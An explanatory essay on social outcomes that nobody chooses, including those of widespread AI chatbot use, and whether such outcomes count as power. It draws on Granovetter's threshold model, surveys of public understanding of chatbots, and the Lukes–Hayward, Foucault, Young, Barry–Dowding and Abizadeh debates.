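# Social Outcomes of AI Use That Nobody Controls, and Whether They Are a Form of Power

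## Outcomes that many people produce and nobody chooses

An aggregate outcome is a social result that many people produce through separate choices but that none of them chose. Traffic jams, bank runs, slang and the price of bread are examples. The use of artificial intelligence (AI) also produces aggregate outcomes. Hundreds of millions of people consult chatbots for their own reasons, and a small number of companies train the chatbots and compete for users. The combined effect can change what people believe, earn or pay, although nobody decided that it should, and it can put about as much pressure on them as a decision by a government or a large firm. Theorists disagree about whether that pressure is a form of power. Some argue that power exists only if somebody holds it, and that the people affected are merely unlucky. Others argue that power can operate with no one in charge of it.

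In the 1920s, the American philosopher John Dewey described this predicament in *The Public and Its Problems*. He compared humanity to a child who has got hold of powerful tools and plays with them, so that whether good or harm follows is mostly an accident. In his account, the tool becomes the master and behaves as though it wanted something, "not because it has a will but because man has not". In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Lazar (2024) opens a chapter on AI and power with this passage. Dewey faults people for having no way to decide together what the tool is for, but his diagnosis leaves open whether anyone in particular could have steered the outcome.

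Adam Ferguson, a philosopher of the Scottish Enlightenment, had noticed the same kind of result in politics. Nations stumble upon institutions, he wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Two centuries later the economist Friedrich Hayek adapted the phrase for the title of an essay, and the idea runs through his account of markets. In an example he gave in 1945, tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, most without knowing why the price rose. Nobody planned the saving, and Hayek doubted that a planner could have arranged it as well. He also denied that such market pressure is coercion, which he defined as one person making another serve his ends. By that definition, nobody has coerced a manufacturer who goes bankrupt over the price of tin, even though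 the price constrained him.

### A riot that hangs on one person

Hayek's tin users end up with a sensible result, but nothing guarantees that, and the result may not resemble what the people involved wanted. The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, built a simple model to show why. Each person has two options, and the appeal of each option depends on how many others have already taken it. His running example is a riot, which becomes safer to join as the crowd grows because the chance of arrest falls. A person's threshold is the number of others who must have joined before the benefits to him outweigh the drawbacks and he joins too. Someone with a threshold of 0 will riot even if he is alone, while someone with a threshold of 90 will wait until 90 others have joined.

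A crowd of 100 people could have thresholds running from 0 to 99, one person at each number, where a person's threshold is how many others must be rioting before they join. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one participant.

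The two crowds have average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51. Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. He concludes that it is risky to infer what a crowd's members are like from what the crowd did.

The mathematics is short. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. At the next step, everyone whose threshold the riot has reached will be in it, so

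r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

The riot stops growing where F(r) = r. After the first broken window, r is 1%. F(1%) is 2% in the original crowd, so the riot grows, but only 1% in the altered crowd, so it stops. Granovetter also studied crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve, and these can tip just as abruptly. With 100 people and a mean threshold of 25, the equation gives about four rioters if the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 12, and practically everybody if it is 13.

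Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly, and Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behavior can make the outcome less sensitive to one person's threshold. If someone in the altered crowd who normally waits for two others joins on a whim after seeing one, the chain starts again. So the swing from 100 rioters to one is an extreme case. Even in a crowd with some randomness, though, nobody could predict the result just from what its members want, because it also depends on how their choices combine. Granovetter lists other applications of the model, including strikes, voting, the spread of inventions and walking out of a boring lecture.

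### Making the difference and having power

Whether the man with a threshold of 1 had power depends on which of two senses political theorists use. Power-to is the ability to bring about an outcome. Rich voters have more power to influence an election than poor ones, as Lazar notes, and a new tool gives power to whoever can use it. Power-over is one party's ability to affect or control what another does, has or believes. In Lazar's example, Alice is trying to get company secrets out of Bob. She can threaten to have his arm broken, which changes his options, or show him evidence that the disclosure would benefit society, which changes his beliefs and desires. Actually breaking his arm would also be an exercise of power over him, since it makes his life go worse whatever he decides.

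Lazar adds a rough test. A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, can do otherwise and is not under someone else's effective control. The man with threshold 1 comes uncomfortably close to passing. Nobody was directing him, he could have gone home, and if he had, 98 other people would have stayed out of the riot.

Someone can make all the difference to an outcome without having power over it. This man has no ability that he could use. He affects the others only because their thresholds happen to rise one by one without a gap. If the person with threshold 2 were replaced by another person with threshold 3, nobody would follow him. His position isn't special either. If the person with threshold 50 were replaced by a second person with threshold 51, the riot would stop at 50 people, so nearly everyone in the square made the difference between a smaller riot and a larger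 one. None of them could have produced a riot of 100 alone, and none could have known what depended on his own decision.

Suppose an organiser has a list of everyone's thresholds. If nobody has a threshold of 1, she can send in a friend to fill the gap and start a riot. If one man does, she can prevent the riot by persuading him to go home. She does have power over the crowd, and she differs from the man in the row only in what she knows and can arrange.

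Lazar measures power-over along several dimensions. Its degree is how substantial and robust its effects on a person are, so deciding whether someone lives is much more power than deciding which advertisements she sees. Its scope is the share of a person's life and choices that it reaches. Its concentration is how many people are subject to the same holder. Aggregate outcomes fit this scheme awkwardly because they have no holder. We can assess how severely an outcome affects people and how much of their lives it reaches, but we can't count how many people are subject to the same holder. An outcome could therefore be as severe and far-reaching as a dictator's decree and still not count as concentrated power.

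The power might belong to the crowd itself, and on this question Lazar distinguishes groups from aggregates. A group, such as the company Meta, has some internal structure, like rules about who belongs or how it decides. An aggregate is a set of people or firms with no such structure, like Facebook's users. A company can also form aims and act on them as a whole, which makes it what philosophers call a group agent. It can decide to change its chatbot, for example, while the chatbot's users have no comparable way to decide together. Lazar accepts that aggregates can have power and thinks that AI systems may come to have it, but he is concerned with what he calls agential power, which always belongs to some agent. Other theorists hold that social structures also have power over people.

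### What goes into the outcomes of AI use

With AI, outcomes that nobody chooses result from a combination of the technology's properties, users' partial understanding of it, and competition between providers (the companies that train AI systems or offer them to users).

The technology matters because one system talks to many people. Many human advisers would have different habits, so some of their errors would cancel out, but a chatbot with a slight leaning brings it into every conversation where the subject comes up. Lazar gives the example of an evenly divided electorate, where shifting each voter by a fraction of a per cent can decide the result. In his example somebody shifts the voters on purpose, but an unintended leaning of the same size would have the same effect.

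Partial understanding means knowing how to use a system without knowing how it produces its output or what its use adds up to. There is decent evidence on whether people know how AI produces its output. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, and Punya Mishra's *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses the answers. Asked what chatbots are for, 86% correctly picked writing and answering questions with text. The poll then asked what the AI is doing when it answers.

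| What the AI does when it answers | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passes on what a human in the background writes | 6% |

The correct answer is that the chatbot guesses the next words. Regular users did no better than the rest, with 27% choosing that answer and 44% choosing the database. Participants in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) made the same mistake. *Privacy and Safety Experiences* points out that the mistake is understandable, because a chatbot does retrieve documents when it has a search tool attached. Even then, the model composes its reply by predicting likely words. The mistake affects behaviour, because someone who believes the answer came from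 a database has little reason to wonder whether the wording of the question helped to produce it.

People who use AI more seem to gain confidence faster than knowledge. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 adults in July and August 2026, asked respondents to judge 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate. Among all respondents, 59% said they understood the basics, and the average score was 48%. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but the average score was 49%. Random guessing would average 50% if "accurate" and "inaccurate" were the only options. The researchers recruited respondents online through a market-research company rather than at random, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off, but that would not easily explain such a wide gap between daily users' confidence and their score.

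The public still has some understanding of generative AI. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Of these, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and most knew that it can invent things that do not exist. People also fill gaps in their knowledge with what *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls folk theories, informal and often unspoken explanations that guide how people use a technology. In the interviews for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, a study of how people in the United States and India get informed, the interviewees had no vocabulary for what a chatbot does and used words like "thinking" and "reading" instead.

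All these surveys concern what users know about how the system works. Users probably know less about what their use adds up to, because each user sees only her own conversations, much as the man in the square sees one broken window and no list of thresholds. Even a user with a perfect score on the Rutgers quiz would not know the combined effect.

Competition limits what a provider can do about these outcomes. *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. OpenAI's ChatGPT reached 44% of adults and Google's Gemini 24%. Those shares add up to well over 49%, so many people must use both and can easily switch between them. Suppose users enjoy a chatbot feature that does harm once millions of people have it. A provider that removes it alone may lose users to a rival that keeps it, and the harm continues.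 If every provider removed it, each would lose few users. Providers can therefore have thresholds, as rioters do. Each may be willing to change once enough others have, yet none goes first. The usage shares show that users have alternatives, but they don't establish that providers are actually stuck in this way.

Any particular case of AI use then raises four questions:

1. What does the technology contribute?
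2. What do the users not know?
3. What does competition add?
4. Who could have acted otherwise?

Whether the case involves agential power depends on the last question, and it is easy to answer yes too readily. Everyone in Granovetter's square could have gone home, but the organiser could have done so knowing what would follow. A provider that keeps records of millions of conversations has at least part of the organiser's list and, unlike its users, can make decisions as a single body. How much it can do with that knowledge before its users leave for a rival varies by case.

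## Housing in American cities and whether power needs a holder

Political theorists have also argued over who could have acted otherwise in cases unrelated to AI. The social theorist Steven Lukes and the political scientist Clarissa Hayward debate this question in their dialogue *Nobody to Shoot?* (2008). Their example is housing in older American cities, where poor and Black residents have trouble finding decent, affordable homes.

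Particular people cause some of this. Landlords turn away Black applicants. Suburban officials forbid apartment buildings, which keeps out anybody who needs to rent. Other officials break no rule, but they could do something about the shortage and don't.

The rest comes from many decisions that nobody coordinated. Over the twentieth century, employers automated their factories and shifted production to other regions and countries. White middle-class households left for the suburbs, where they could get good public services for relatively low taxes. Most of the people who made these decisions did not intend to harm those who stayed. But together the decisions drained the cities' tax revenue just as large numbers of African Americans were arriving from the rural South and needed affordable housing.

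Both theorists accept this history, think the result is wrong, and think people could change it. They disagree about whether the uncoordinated part of the history has anything to do with power.

### Why Lukes ties power to responsibility

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974, expanded in 2005), Lukes distinguished three dimensions of power over others. Suppose some tenants want a law against discrimination by landlords. If the landlords defeat the proposal in a council vote, they use the first dimension, prevailing over open opposition. Political scientists such as Robert Dahl had studied this form of power by looking at who got their way in public decisions. If the landlords persuade the council never to discuss the proposal, they use the second dimension, control of the agenda, which Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added in 1962.

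In the third dimension, which Lukes added himself, the landlords influence what the tenants want or believe, against the tenants' interests, so that the tenants never ask for a law. An observer sees no conflict and has to infer the power from the claim that, without this influence, the tenants would have thought and acted in line with their real interests. Critics called the idea of real interests unscientific or paternalist because it lets a theorist overrule what people say they want.

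The three dimensions describe what the powerful do but leave open who can be powerful. Lukes attributes power to agents, whether individuals or organised groups. On his broad view of agency, they can have power they never use, and they can affect others without intending to or by doing nothing. An official who has never noticed that her town's housing rules exclude the poor may still have power over them.

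Lukes reaches this view by asking what we need a concept of power for, a question he takes from the philosopher Peter Morriss. Morriss says we use the concept to work out who can help or hinder us (Brian Barry's example is the CIA, which needs to know whom to bribe), whom to hold responsible for what happens to others, and how far a society leaves its citizens free from other people's power and able to meet their own needs. Lukes puts most weight on responsibility. We often hold people responsible for harm they neither intended nor actively caused, so a concept of power limited to deliberate acts would exclude many of them.

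His test is therefore whether the agent could have acted otherwise and, by doing so, made a significant difference, alone or in alliance with others. Someone whose circumstances allow only one course of action has no power and only passes the pressure on. The discriminating landlord meets the test, and so does the official who could challenge the ban on apartment buildings. According to Lukes, the departing households do not. Together they produce a structural constraint, a limit on people's options that comes from roles, rules, incentives and many people's conduct rather than from one agent's decision. A single outcome can result partly from power and partly from structural constraint, and Lukes would explain each part accordingly.

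### New Orleans after the flood

Lukes contrasts this with New Orleans, which Hurricane Katrina flooded in 2005. Two years later, a housing shortage had nearly doubled the cost of renting there. The Federal Emergency Management Agency announced that it would close all its trailer camps for the hurricanes' victims, and a spokesman said it was up to individuals to find something suitable. The city's housing authority approved demolishing 4,000 damaged public housing units and planned to replace them with projects that many former residents could not afford. Lukes thinks the word "power" plainly fits here, because particular organisations made these decisions and could have made different ones.

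He is just as interested in how officials explained their conduct during the flood. The Pentagon hesitated to send combat troops, and Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, pointed out that under the Constitution state and local officials respond first. Warren Evans, a county sheriff in Michigan, ignored his governor's plea to wait for formal requests and sent supplies and a rescue team. He told reporters that he could see people dying on television and could not in good conscience wait. Other politicians said that the system had failed, and *Time* put that explanation on its cover.

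Lukes warns that powerful people can escape their responsibilities by blaming the system, because if everybody is responsible for a disaster, nobody in particular has to answer for it. The sheriff is useful evidence because he was under similar pressure to wait and did not. His example doesn't settle the matter, since sending a rescue team is a much smaller step than sending soldiers into a state whose governor has not agreed. Lukes himself concedes that it takes judgement to say where an agent's power ends and structural constraint begins, and that the people involved and those watching will disagree.

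### Constraints that nobody is to blame for

Hayward objects that Lukes's test leaves out much of what makes power worth studying. In her view, a constraint on people's freedom belongs in the study of power if it is significant, inegalitarian and remediable, even if nobody is to blame for it. Suburban flight meets all three conditions. She denies that markets or technology made it inevitable, since governments and investors chose to put money into the suburbs and take it out of the cities.

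Local control is one of the rules that encouraged segregation. American municipalities can decide how owners may use land, and they can spend the taxes they raise on their own residents only. A well-off household can therefore leave a city's problems behind by moving across a boundary. Legal scholars have proposed limiting this autonomy, and Hayward points out that they can make the case without first identifying someone morally responsible for segregation.

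Her best evidence is the history of the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a New Deal agency that insured mortgages. It lowered down payments and interest rates and gave borrowers longer to repay, which let many white working-class and middle-class families buy a home for the first time. The agency guaranteed mortgages only in racially segregated neighbourhoods. Up to the early 1960s, it insured close to a third of new housing in the country, and less than 2% of the mortgages went to African Americans.

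Lukes's account fits the original policy well, because officials designed it, could have designed a fairer one, and did great harm by their choice. But the programme also gave white homeowners a lasting financial interest in keeping their neighbourhoods exclusive. Hayward writes that by 2008 no government agency still discriminated in mortgage lending, yet homeowners who were simply protecting their investments went on producing much the same inequality. If power needs a holder, it had largely disappeared by then, although the people shut out of the suburbs may have noticed little change. Lukes can still call the old officials historically responsible, his term for cases where we trace an outcome back to particular actors. That explains how the constraint arose, but not whether to call it power now.

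Even the people who pass Lukes's test have less freedom to act than they seem to. A suburban official answers to voters who already live in the suburb, and the renters its rules exclude cannot vote there. Her town also competes with its neighbours for businesses and wealthy residents. Replacing her with a kinder official may change little while those pressures remain. Lukes accepts this description but concludes that she still has some power, though it is limited.

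Hayward argues that structures can have power over people without fully controlling them. A defender of the suburbs might object that structures don't force anyone to do anything, and that some poor families do find good homes. But tenants can sometimes outwit a bad landlord too, and he still has power over them because he makes some of their options much harder to take. Structures do the same through expectations that rewards and penalties keep in place. Hayward is right that incomplete control is no reason to deny structures power, but Lukes's main reason for denying it was that we can't demand an explanation from a structure, such as a zoning map, as we can from a landlord.

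### Responsibility without blame

Hayward still wants somebody to do something about the zoning map, and she draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young to make the case. Young argued that people can share political responsibility for an injustice without being to blame for it. This responsibility is a duty to help change a harmful process that they contribute to. A family that moves to a suburb for its schools has done nothing wrong in the ordinary sense, but it has added a little to a process that leaves other families with worse schools. According to Young, that contribution gives the family a duty to help change the process.

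As Marin (2024), in *Structural Responsibility*, explains, Young distinguished this duty from the collective responsibility of an organised body such as a company. Each person bears it individually but can discharge it only by joining others, for example by campaigning or by persuading neighbours that homelessness is a question of justice. How much a person should do depends on four things:

- **Power.** People with more influence over the process should do more.
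- **Privilege.** So should those who benefit from the injustice, who can usually act at lower cost.
- **Interest.** The victims have the most to gain and often understand the problem best, so they should lead.
- **Collective ability.** People who already belong to an organisation, such as a union or a church, can use it.

Young's example of collective ability is the campaign by American students against sweatshops in the late 1990s. The students pressed their universities, which had more influence over how clothes were made than individual shoppers did.

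Alasia Nuti, another theorist of structural injustice, thinks that Young is too lenient on the powerful, because states can influence these processes and deserve moral blame, while an ordinary individual contributes practically nothing to them. Marin agrees about the individual's contribution but thinks that Young misunderstands where people get the ability to change things. In Young's account, they step out of their social positions and persuade one another as fellow citizens. Marin replies that the students' position was part of their strength, because people regarded college students as respectable and knowledgeable. Similarly, a homeowner who speaks up for apartments at a suburban zoning meeting may get a hearing that an excluded renter would not.

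### Foucault's strategies without a strategist

Hayward's approach also draws partly on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who went further in separating power from those who hold it. In *Method*, a chapter of the first volume of his *History of Sexuality*, he denies that power is a possession. He argues that people exercise it from innumerable points, within every kind of relationship. He calls power relations "both intentional and nonsubjective", and the two adjectives are compatible because they apply at different levels.

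At the local level, people have aims and often state them openly. Their tactics connect, spread and form larger systems. Such a system can have a clear logic and a discernible purpose, although nobody invented it. Foucault therefore advises against looking for a headquarters that directs the whole, whether in the governing class or among those who make the most important economic decisions.

Housing fits this description rather well. A lender wants safe loans, a planning board wants high property values, and a family wants a good school. Each could state its aim without embarrassment, yet together they can keep Black households out about as well as a deliberate plan would. The separate aims and the way they combine may explain the whole pattern, as thresholds did for Granovetter's riot. If so, there is no need to attribute an aim to the pattern itself, and "strategy" is only a figure of speech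 for the combined effect.

The philosopher Nancy Fraser raised the best-known objection to Foucault's account of power. Foucault urges people to resist domination, but in *Foucault on Modern Power*, Fraser (1981) asks why struggle is better than submission. By his own account every social practice involves power, so the presence of power alone cannot make a practice wrong. Fraser accepts that all practices constrain people, since even speaking a language means following its rules. But coercing people to extract information from them is a different kind of constraint and calls for a different judgement. Foucault calls both "power" and offers no standard for telling the acceptable forms from the rest.

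*A minimum of domination* (Freyenhagen, 2026) defends Foucault by arguing that his work focuses on effects of domination, in which people accept existing power relations as if they were inevitable and fixed, and that theory can help them see otherwise. This makes the target of his critique much narrower, but explaining why people ought to be free to change those relations still requires a moral argument.

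Hayward supplies such a standard in *On power and responsibility* (2006), proposing that a power relation is more legitimate the more it enables the people it affects to help shape it. Suburban zoning does badly by that standard, because renters who cannot afford to live in a town have no say in the rules that keep them out. Fraser's objection therefore counts against Foucault much more than against Hayward.

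### How the dialogue ends

Lukes ends by arguing that Hayward's own goal supports his view. She wants people to become more able to change, together, the conditions they live under. He says this ability is itself a power of agents, even if they use it on structures. He sees no reason why a constraint must count as power before anyone can study it or campaign against it. He also concedes that officials who did nothing to cause the housing problem are responsible, and therefore powerful, to the extent that they could help remedy it.

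Hayward grants that talk of structural constraint can help guilty people escape responsibility, but denies that it must. A scholar can analyse the overall pattern and, as a citizen, still hold a landlord who discriminates responsible. She sees the opposite danger in applying the word "power" only where there is a culprit, because this gives people who defend inequality an easy excuse. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout defended the division of cities into many small municipalities, arguing that people could choose their preferred mix of taxes and services by moving. Hayward imagines a present-day follower of Tiebout who says that nobody planned the resulting inequality and no bad people caused it, so there is nothing wrong with it.

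In their conclusion, Hayward and Lukes agree about who is subject to power but disagree about its sources. They write that Lukes's approach may overlook constraints that people could remove, and that Hayward's may lose sight of the people responsible for those constraints.

The title comes from John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), which the paper quotes at the end. In the passage, a tractor driver comes to knock down a tenant farmer's shack, and the farmer threatens to shoot him. The driver answers that he would lose his job if he refused, and that another man would soon replace him. His orders come from the bank. The farmer proposes to shoot the bank's president, but the driver has heard that the bank takes orders from the East. When the farmer asks whom they can shoot, the driver says that maybe there is nobody.

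The scene can support either theorist's view. Hayward can point out that killing the driver would not save the shack, while Lukes can answer that the driver has a strong motive to say he has no choice, and that the farmer never gets to question the people in the East.

### Keeping the word for agents, or extending it to both

Lazar sides with Lukes for a less moral reason. He describes social structures as networks of roles, incentives, norms and shared beliefs that make certain outcomes more likely for certain kinds of people. He admits that if one person's decision had the same effects, we would say that this person had power over the others. He also admits that the word "power" suits both cases and that he cannot settle the dispute. He reserves the word for agents because we have other words for what structures do. We can fully describe what a housing market does by saying that it distributes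 opportunities unfairly, but no other concept describes the relation between two agents when one can control the other.

Hayward could answer that "unfair distribution" leaves something out. Lottery winners and losers also end up with unequal shares, but the losers don't live under rules that others maintain without giving them a say. Lazar's argument is strongest where structures only produce unequal results, and weaker where they also exclude people from deciding. He still treats structures as important. In his own example, American law and policing give white people power over Black people, so anyone studying agential power has to study structures too.

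In *Re-structuring Power*, the political scientist Stephen Bates (2010) argues that neither party to the dialogue fully shows how power exists in structures as well as in agents. Vogler (2013) sets out the details in *Eine kritische Auseinandersetzung mit Stephen Bates Weiterentwicklung*, a German thesis on the dispute. According to Bates, Lukes cannot fully explain what the structure contributed once he has found a responsible agent. A landlord can refuse a tenant only because property law gives that right to whoever holds the position of owner.

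Hayward defined power in an earlier book as a network of boundaries that limit what is socially possible. Bates objects that the definition still makes sense if you replace "power" with "structure", which suggests that she has two words for one thing. He also complains that she comes close to saying that structures determine what people do. Because she describes structures as shared expectations, he thinks she has merely moved power from individuals to the collection of people who share those expectations.

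Bates himself proposes that power is a capacity, and that structures and agents both have capacities of their own. He adapts a definition from the philosopher Rom Harré, in which a thing has the power to do something if its nature enables it to do so under the right conditions. He treats structures as systems of relations between social positions. A German chancellor, for example, exercises powers that come with the office, while her capacity to reflect or sympathise belongs to her as a person.

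This explains the landlord's case well, but it settles the dispute by answering a different question. In Harré's sense, a river has the power to flood a city. No one doubts that structures have effects, but Lukes wanted to know who is responsible for them. Vogler, who is broadly sympathetic to Bates, adds that Bates never makes clear how the power of structures relates to the power of agents.

### What turns on the word

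Applied to particular kinds of conduct, the two positions in the dialogue are closer than its title suggests.

| Conduct | Lukes | Hayward |
|---|---|---|
| A landlord refuses Black tenants | Power, with blame | Power, with blame |
| An official leaves a ban on apartment buildings in place | Power through inaction | Power, but the pressures on the official matter too |
| A white family moves to a suburb | No power, but a contribution to a structural constraint | A contribution to a power relation, with no blame but shared political responsibility |
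| Towns spend their taxes only on their own residents | A structural constraint that people can change | A form of power that people can change |

They agree on the facts, including what caused the housing shortage, and further research into mortgage records would not make either change position. According to Vogler, the political theorist Keith Dowding argues more generally that we can often remove the word "power" from a sentence about structures without changing its empirical implications. Dowding exempts deeper accounts of structure, but his argument holds in the housing case.

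Lukes and Hayward also largely agree on remedies. Lukes mentions challenges to exclusionary zoning and wider jurisdictions for the bodies that make housing decisions, and Hayward wants to limit local autonomy. Hayward also wants courts to return to an older test for discrimination. She says the Supreme Court once accepted evidence of discriminatory effects but later required proof that a public body had intended them. Lukes's definition of power does not require intention either, so both positions are broader than the law as Hayward describes it. They would differ only on a harmful pattern to which no official or institution had contributed, even by failing to act.

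The two sides disagree about duties, but only narrowly. Young and Hayward think contributing to a harmful process is enough to create a duty, while Lukes thinks being able to help can make people politically responsible even if they contributed nothing. Young would still ask a retired couple who left the city in 1965 and now have little influence to join a campaign. Lukes would look first to a newly elected governor who had no part in the problem. Young also asks more of people with more power, so she would expect a lot from the governor too, but only if the governor had contributed at all.

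Lukes also predicts that Hayward's vocabulary will give powerful officials an excuse, and Hayward predicts that Lukes's will give comfortable homeowners one. These are empirical claims about how people respond to words, and the evidence for them is thin. Lukes relies on statements that politicians made after Katrina, and Hayward relies on a hypothetical follower of Tiebout.

A harder problem for Lukes's test is that it counts agents who could make a difference in alliance with others. White homeowners could in principle have organised and demanded open suburbs, so he needs to explain why they did not have power too. He could best answer that a housing agency has procedures for reaching a decision and the homeowners had none, but people can create procedures. The easier it is for people to organise, the less convincing it is to say that they could not have acted otherwise. The boundary between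 structural constraint and power held by agents can therefore shift even if the outcome stays the same.

An AI provider is more like the suburban official than like the homeowners, because it can decide as a single body. If it says that competition left it no choice, the Michigan sheriff's example suggests looking for a similar company that faced the same pressure and acted differently. A rival that dropped a harmful feature and kept its users would be strong evidence against the excuse.

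## Governments and investors, and whether they have power or luck

In "The Market as Prison" (1982), the American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that many market reforms automatically bring punishment on the governments that make them. If a government doubled the minimum wage overnight, for example, some firms would hire fewer people, others would postpone investments or move abroad, and voters who lost their jobs would blame the government. The firms wouldn't have to coordinate, since each would only be protecting its own profits. According to Lindblom, politicians who can see this coming drop such reforms before any business has to object.

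*Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) explains that the punishment is possible because a market runs on inducements. A government cannot compel people to invest or hire, so it has to make both attractive. Lindblom concluded that the market therefore confines policy too tightly for any market society to become fully democratic, though he also argued that no democratic nation-state has ever arisen without a market system.

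How tightly the fear of losing investment constrains governments varies by country. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, point out that Scandinavian countries distribute income and provide welfare quite differently from other capitalist states, although all of them face international competition. According to Duck of Minerva's *The Structural Power of Business*, Lindblom also thought that governments have resources that business needs. So investors don't dictate policy. Still, when a finance minister abandons a tax increase for fear of losing investment, businesses get what they want even though none of them made the decision or asked for it.

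Lukes would ask whether any of them could have acted otherwise, and Hayward would ask whether people could change the arrangement. The political theorists Brian Barry and Keith Dowding asked the more basic question of whether getting what you want is any evidence of power.

### Luck that comes with a position

In "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?" (1980), Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as how much trying raises that probability. Suppose a shop owner wants low taxes, and there is a 90% chance that parliament will keep them low if she does nothing and a 91% chance if she lobbies. Her luck is 90% and her decisiveness is one percentage point. She will very likely get the low taxes she wants, but she has almost no influence over whether she does.

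For Barry, an actor's power depends on how decisive it would be if others wanted something else. The more opposition it can overcome, the more power it has. Lukes and Haglund give the example that if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but that doesn't make it more powerful.

Dowding built on this distinction in two books in the 1990s. To assess an actor's power, he keeps the actor the same, varies what everybody else wants, and asks how likely the actor would be to succeed by acting. But some people regularly get what they want without acting, because of their position in society. Dowding calls this systematic luck, which he describes as "closer to fortune or destiny than to simple chance". Capitalists are his main example. A government that tried to replace capitalism would face an election long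 before voters saw any benefit, so no government tries, and capitalists keep their property without having to defend it.

Property developers can be lucky in the same way. In a city where most residents want growth, developers get permission to build, and would get it even if they couldn't overcome any opposition. According to Dowding, powerful people can respond when someone challenges their interests, while people who are merely lucky cannot. To find out whether developers have power, we therefore need a case where residents turn against growth. Similarly, if we know only that businesses prosper under low taxes, we can't tell whether they have power, luck or both.

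Dowding also warns against what he calls the blame fallacy, the assumption that if some people are powerless, other people must be stopping them from getting what they want. Often nobody is stopping them. A large group may fail to get something its members all want because each would rather leave the campaigning to the others.

Lukes and Haglund agree that benefiting from something doesn't prove power, but they think "luck" explains nothing. One lottery win may be luck, but if the same family won every year, we would look for an explanation. People made the laws and institutions that produce capitalists' good fortune, though it may look arbitrary at any one moment. Some of workers' difficulty in organising also comes from their employers, because American companies that illegally punish workers for trying to form a union face only mild penalties.

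Dowding could accept most of this history. A group may have used power to gain a position in which it is now merely lucky, much as the Federal Housing Administration left white homeowners with advantages they no longer had to fight for. Lukes and Haglund argue more convincingly that capitalists constrain politicians simply by running their businesses in the normal way. A government can lose votes when a factory closes, whatever the owner intended. If they are right, the answer to Dowding's question of whether capitalists could respond to a challenge is yes, because their ordinary business decisions are the response.

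Barry himself did not think that capitalists were only lucky. Dowding (2003) defended the idea against him in *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck*, arguing that his own definitions produce fewer anomalies and suit empirical research better. In the same issue of the journal, Barry (2003) replied in *Capitalists Rule. OK?* that capitalists collectively have power over governments, just as consumers collectively have power over producers. Dowding accepted that voters collectively have power over governments, and Barry saw no plausible way to accept this while denying the other two claims. He considered the voters' power the most doubtful of the three. That seems fair, since investors can move money on any weekday, while voters wait years to choose among a few parties.

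The title of Dowding's later reply to commentators, *Individually lucky, collectively powerful* (2021), suggests how both of them could be right. One shop owner may benefit from low taxes without having any power over them, while business owners together do have that power. But business owners have no way of deciding anything together, so it is odd to say that they hold power in the way a company or a ministry does.

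### Power without giving orders

In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) argues that some of the people Dowding calls lucky do have power, even as individuals. He starts from the idea that an agent's power is the capacity to get what the agent might want, so causing an outcome is not enough to count as exercising power. A man who takes out his wallet to give alms, and so attracts a mugger, has helped to cause the mugging, but he hasn't exercised power because he didn't want it to happen. An undercover police officer who takes out his wallet to catch the mugger has exercised power, because he wanted to attract him.

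Abizadeh calls this the welcome test. After the event, the test is whether the agent favoured the outcome. Before the event, it is whether the outcome would happen if the agent were to favour it. Many theorists add that an agent's power must work through deliberate actions, and that those actions must make a difference to what happens. Abizadeh rejects both conditions and also denies that the agent must play any part in causing the outcome.

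To show that a cause need not make a difference, Abizadeh describes three assassins who push a car over a cliff with their victim in the trunk. Any two of them could do it, but none could do it alone. If one had stayed at home, the victim would have died anyway, so no single assassin made the difference. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that none of them had any part in the killing. Abizadeh applies a test from legal theory called NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). The first and second assassins' pushes are sufficient together but not separately, so each is a necessary element of that pair. The third assassin's push is a necessary element of the other two pairs. Each assassin is therefore a partial cause of the death and has some power, but only together with others.

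Power can also work without deliberate action by the person who holds it. Abizadeh imagines a mafia godfather whose henchmen know him so well that they carry out his wishes before he expresses them. When a police officer is building a case against him, the henchmen realise that he would want the officer dead and kill the officer without telling him. The godfather has done nothing, but most people would say that he got what he wanted because of his power, and many less powerful gangsters would envy him for not having to give orders.

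Lindblom's story about investment is similar. A capitalist owns a giant corporation and will move it to wherever company taxes are lowest. The government knows this because any company in that position would do the same, even though he has done nothing to show it, so it keeps taxes low. The capitalist makes no threat and has no wish to harm anyone. Abizadeh calls this kind of power elicitory because it elicits outcomes from other people, and structural when the agent has it because of a position in society. On this view, unlike Hayward's, the power belongs to the capitalist and not to the structure.

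One objection is that the godfather and the capitalist may just have ordinary agential power in reserve, since, if crossed, the godfather could have disloyal henchmen killed and the capitalist could leave. Abizadeh answers that the godfather would get the same obedience if the henchmen wrongly believed that he could punish them. He also describes a godfather who is too old to leave his bed and has no means of revenge, but whose henchmen serve him because they can't imagine any other life.

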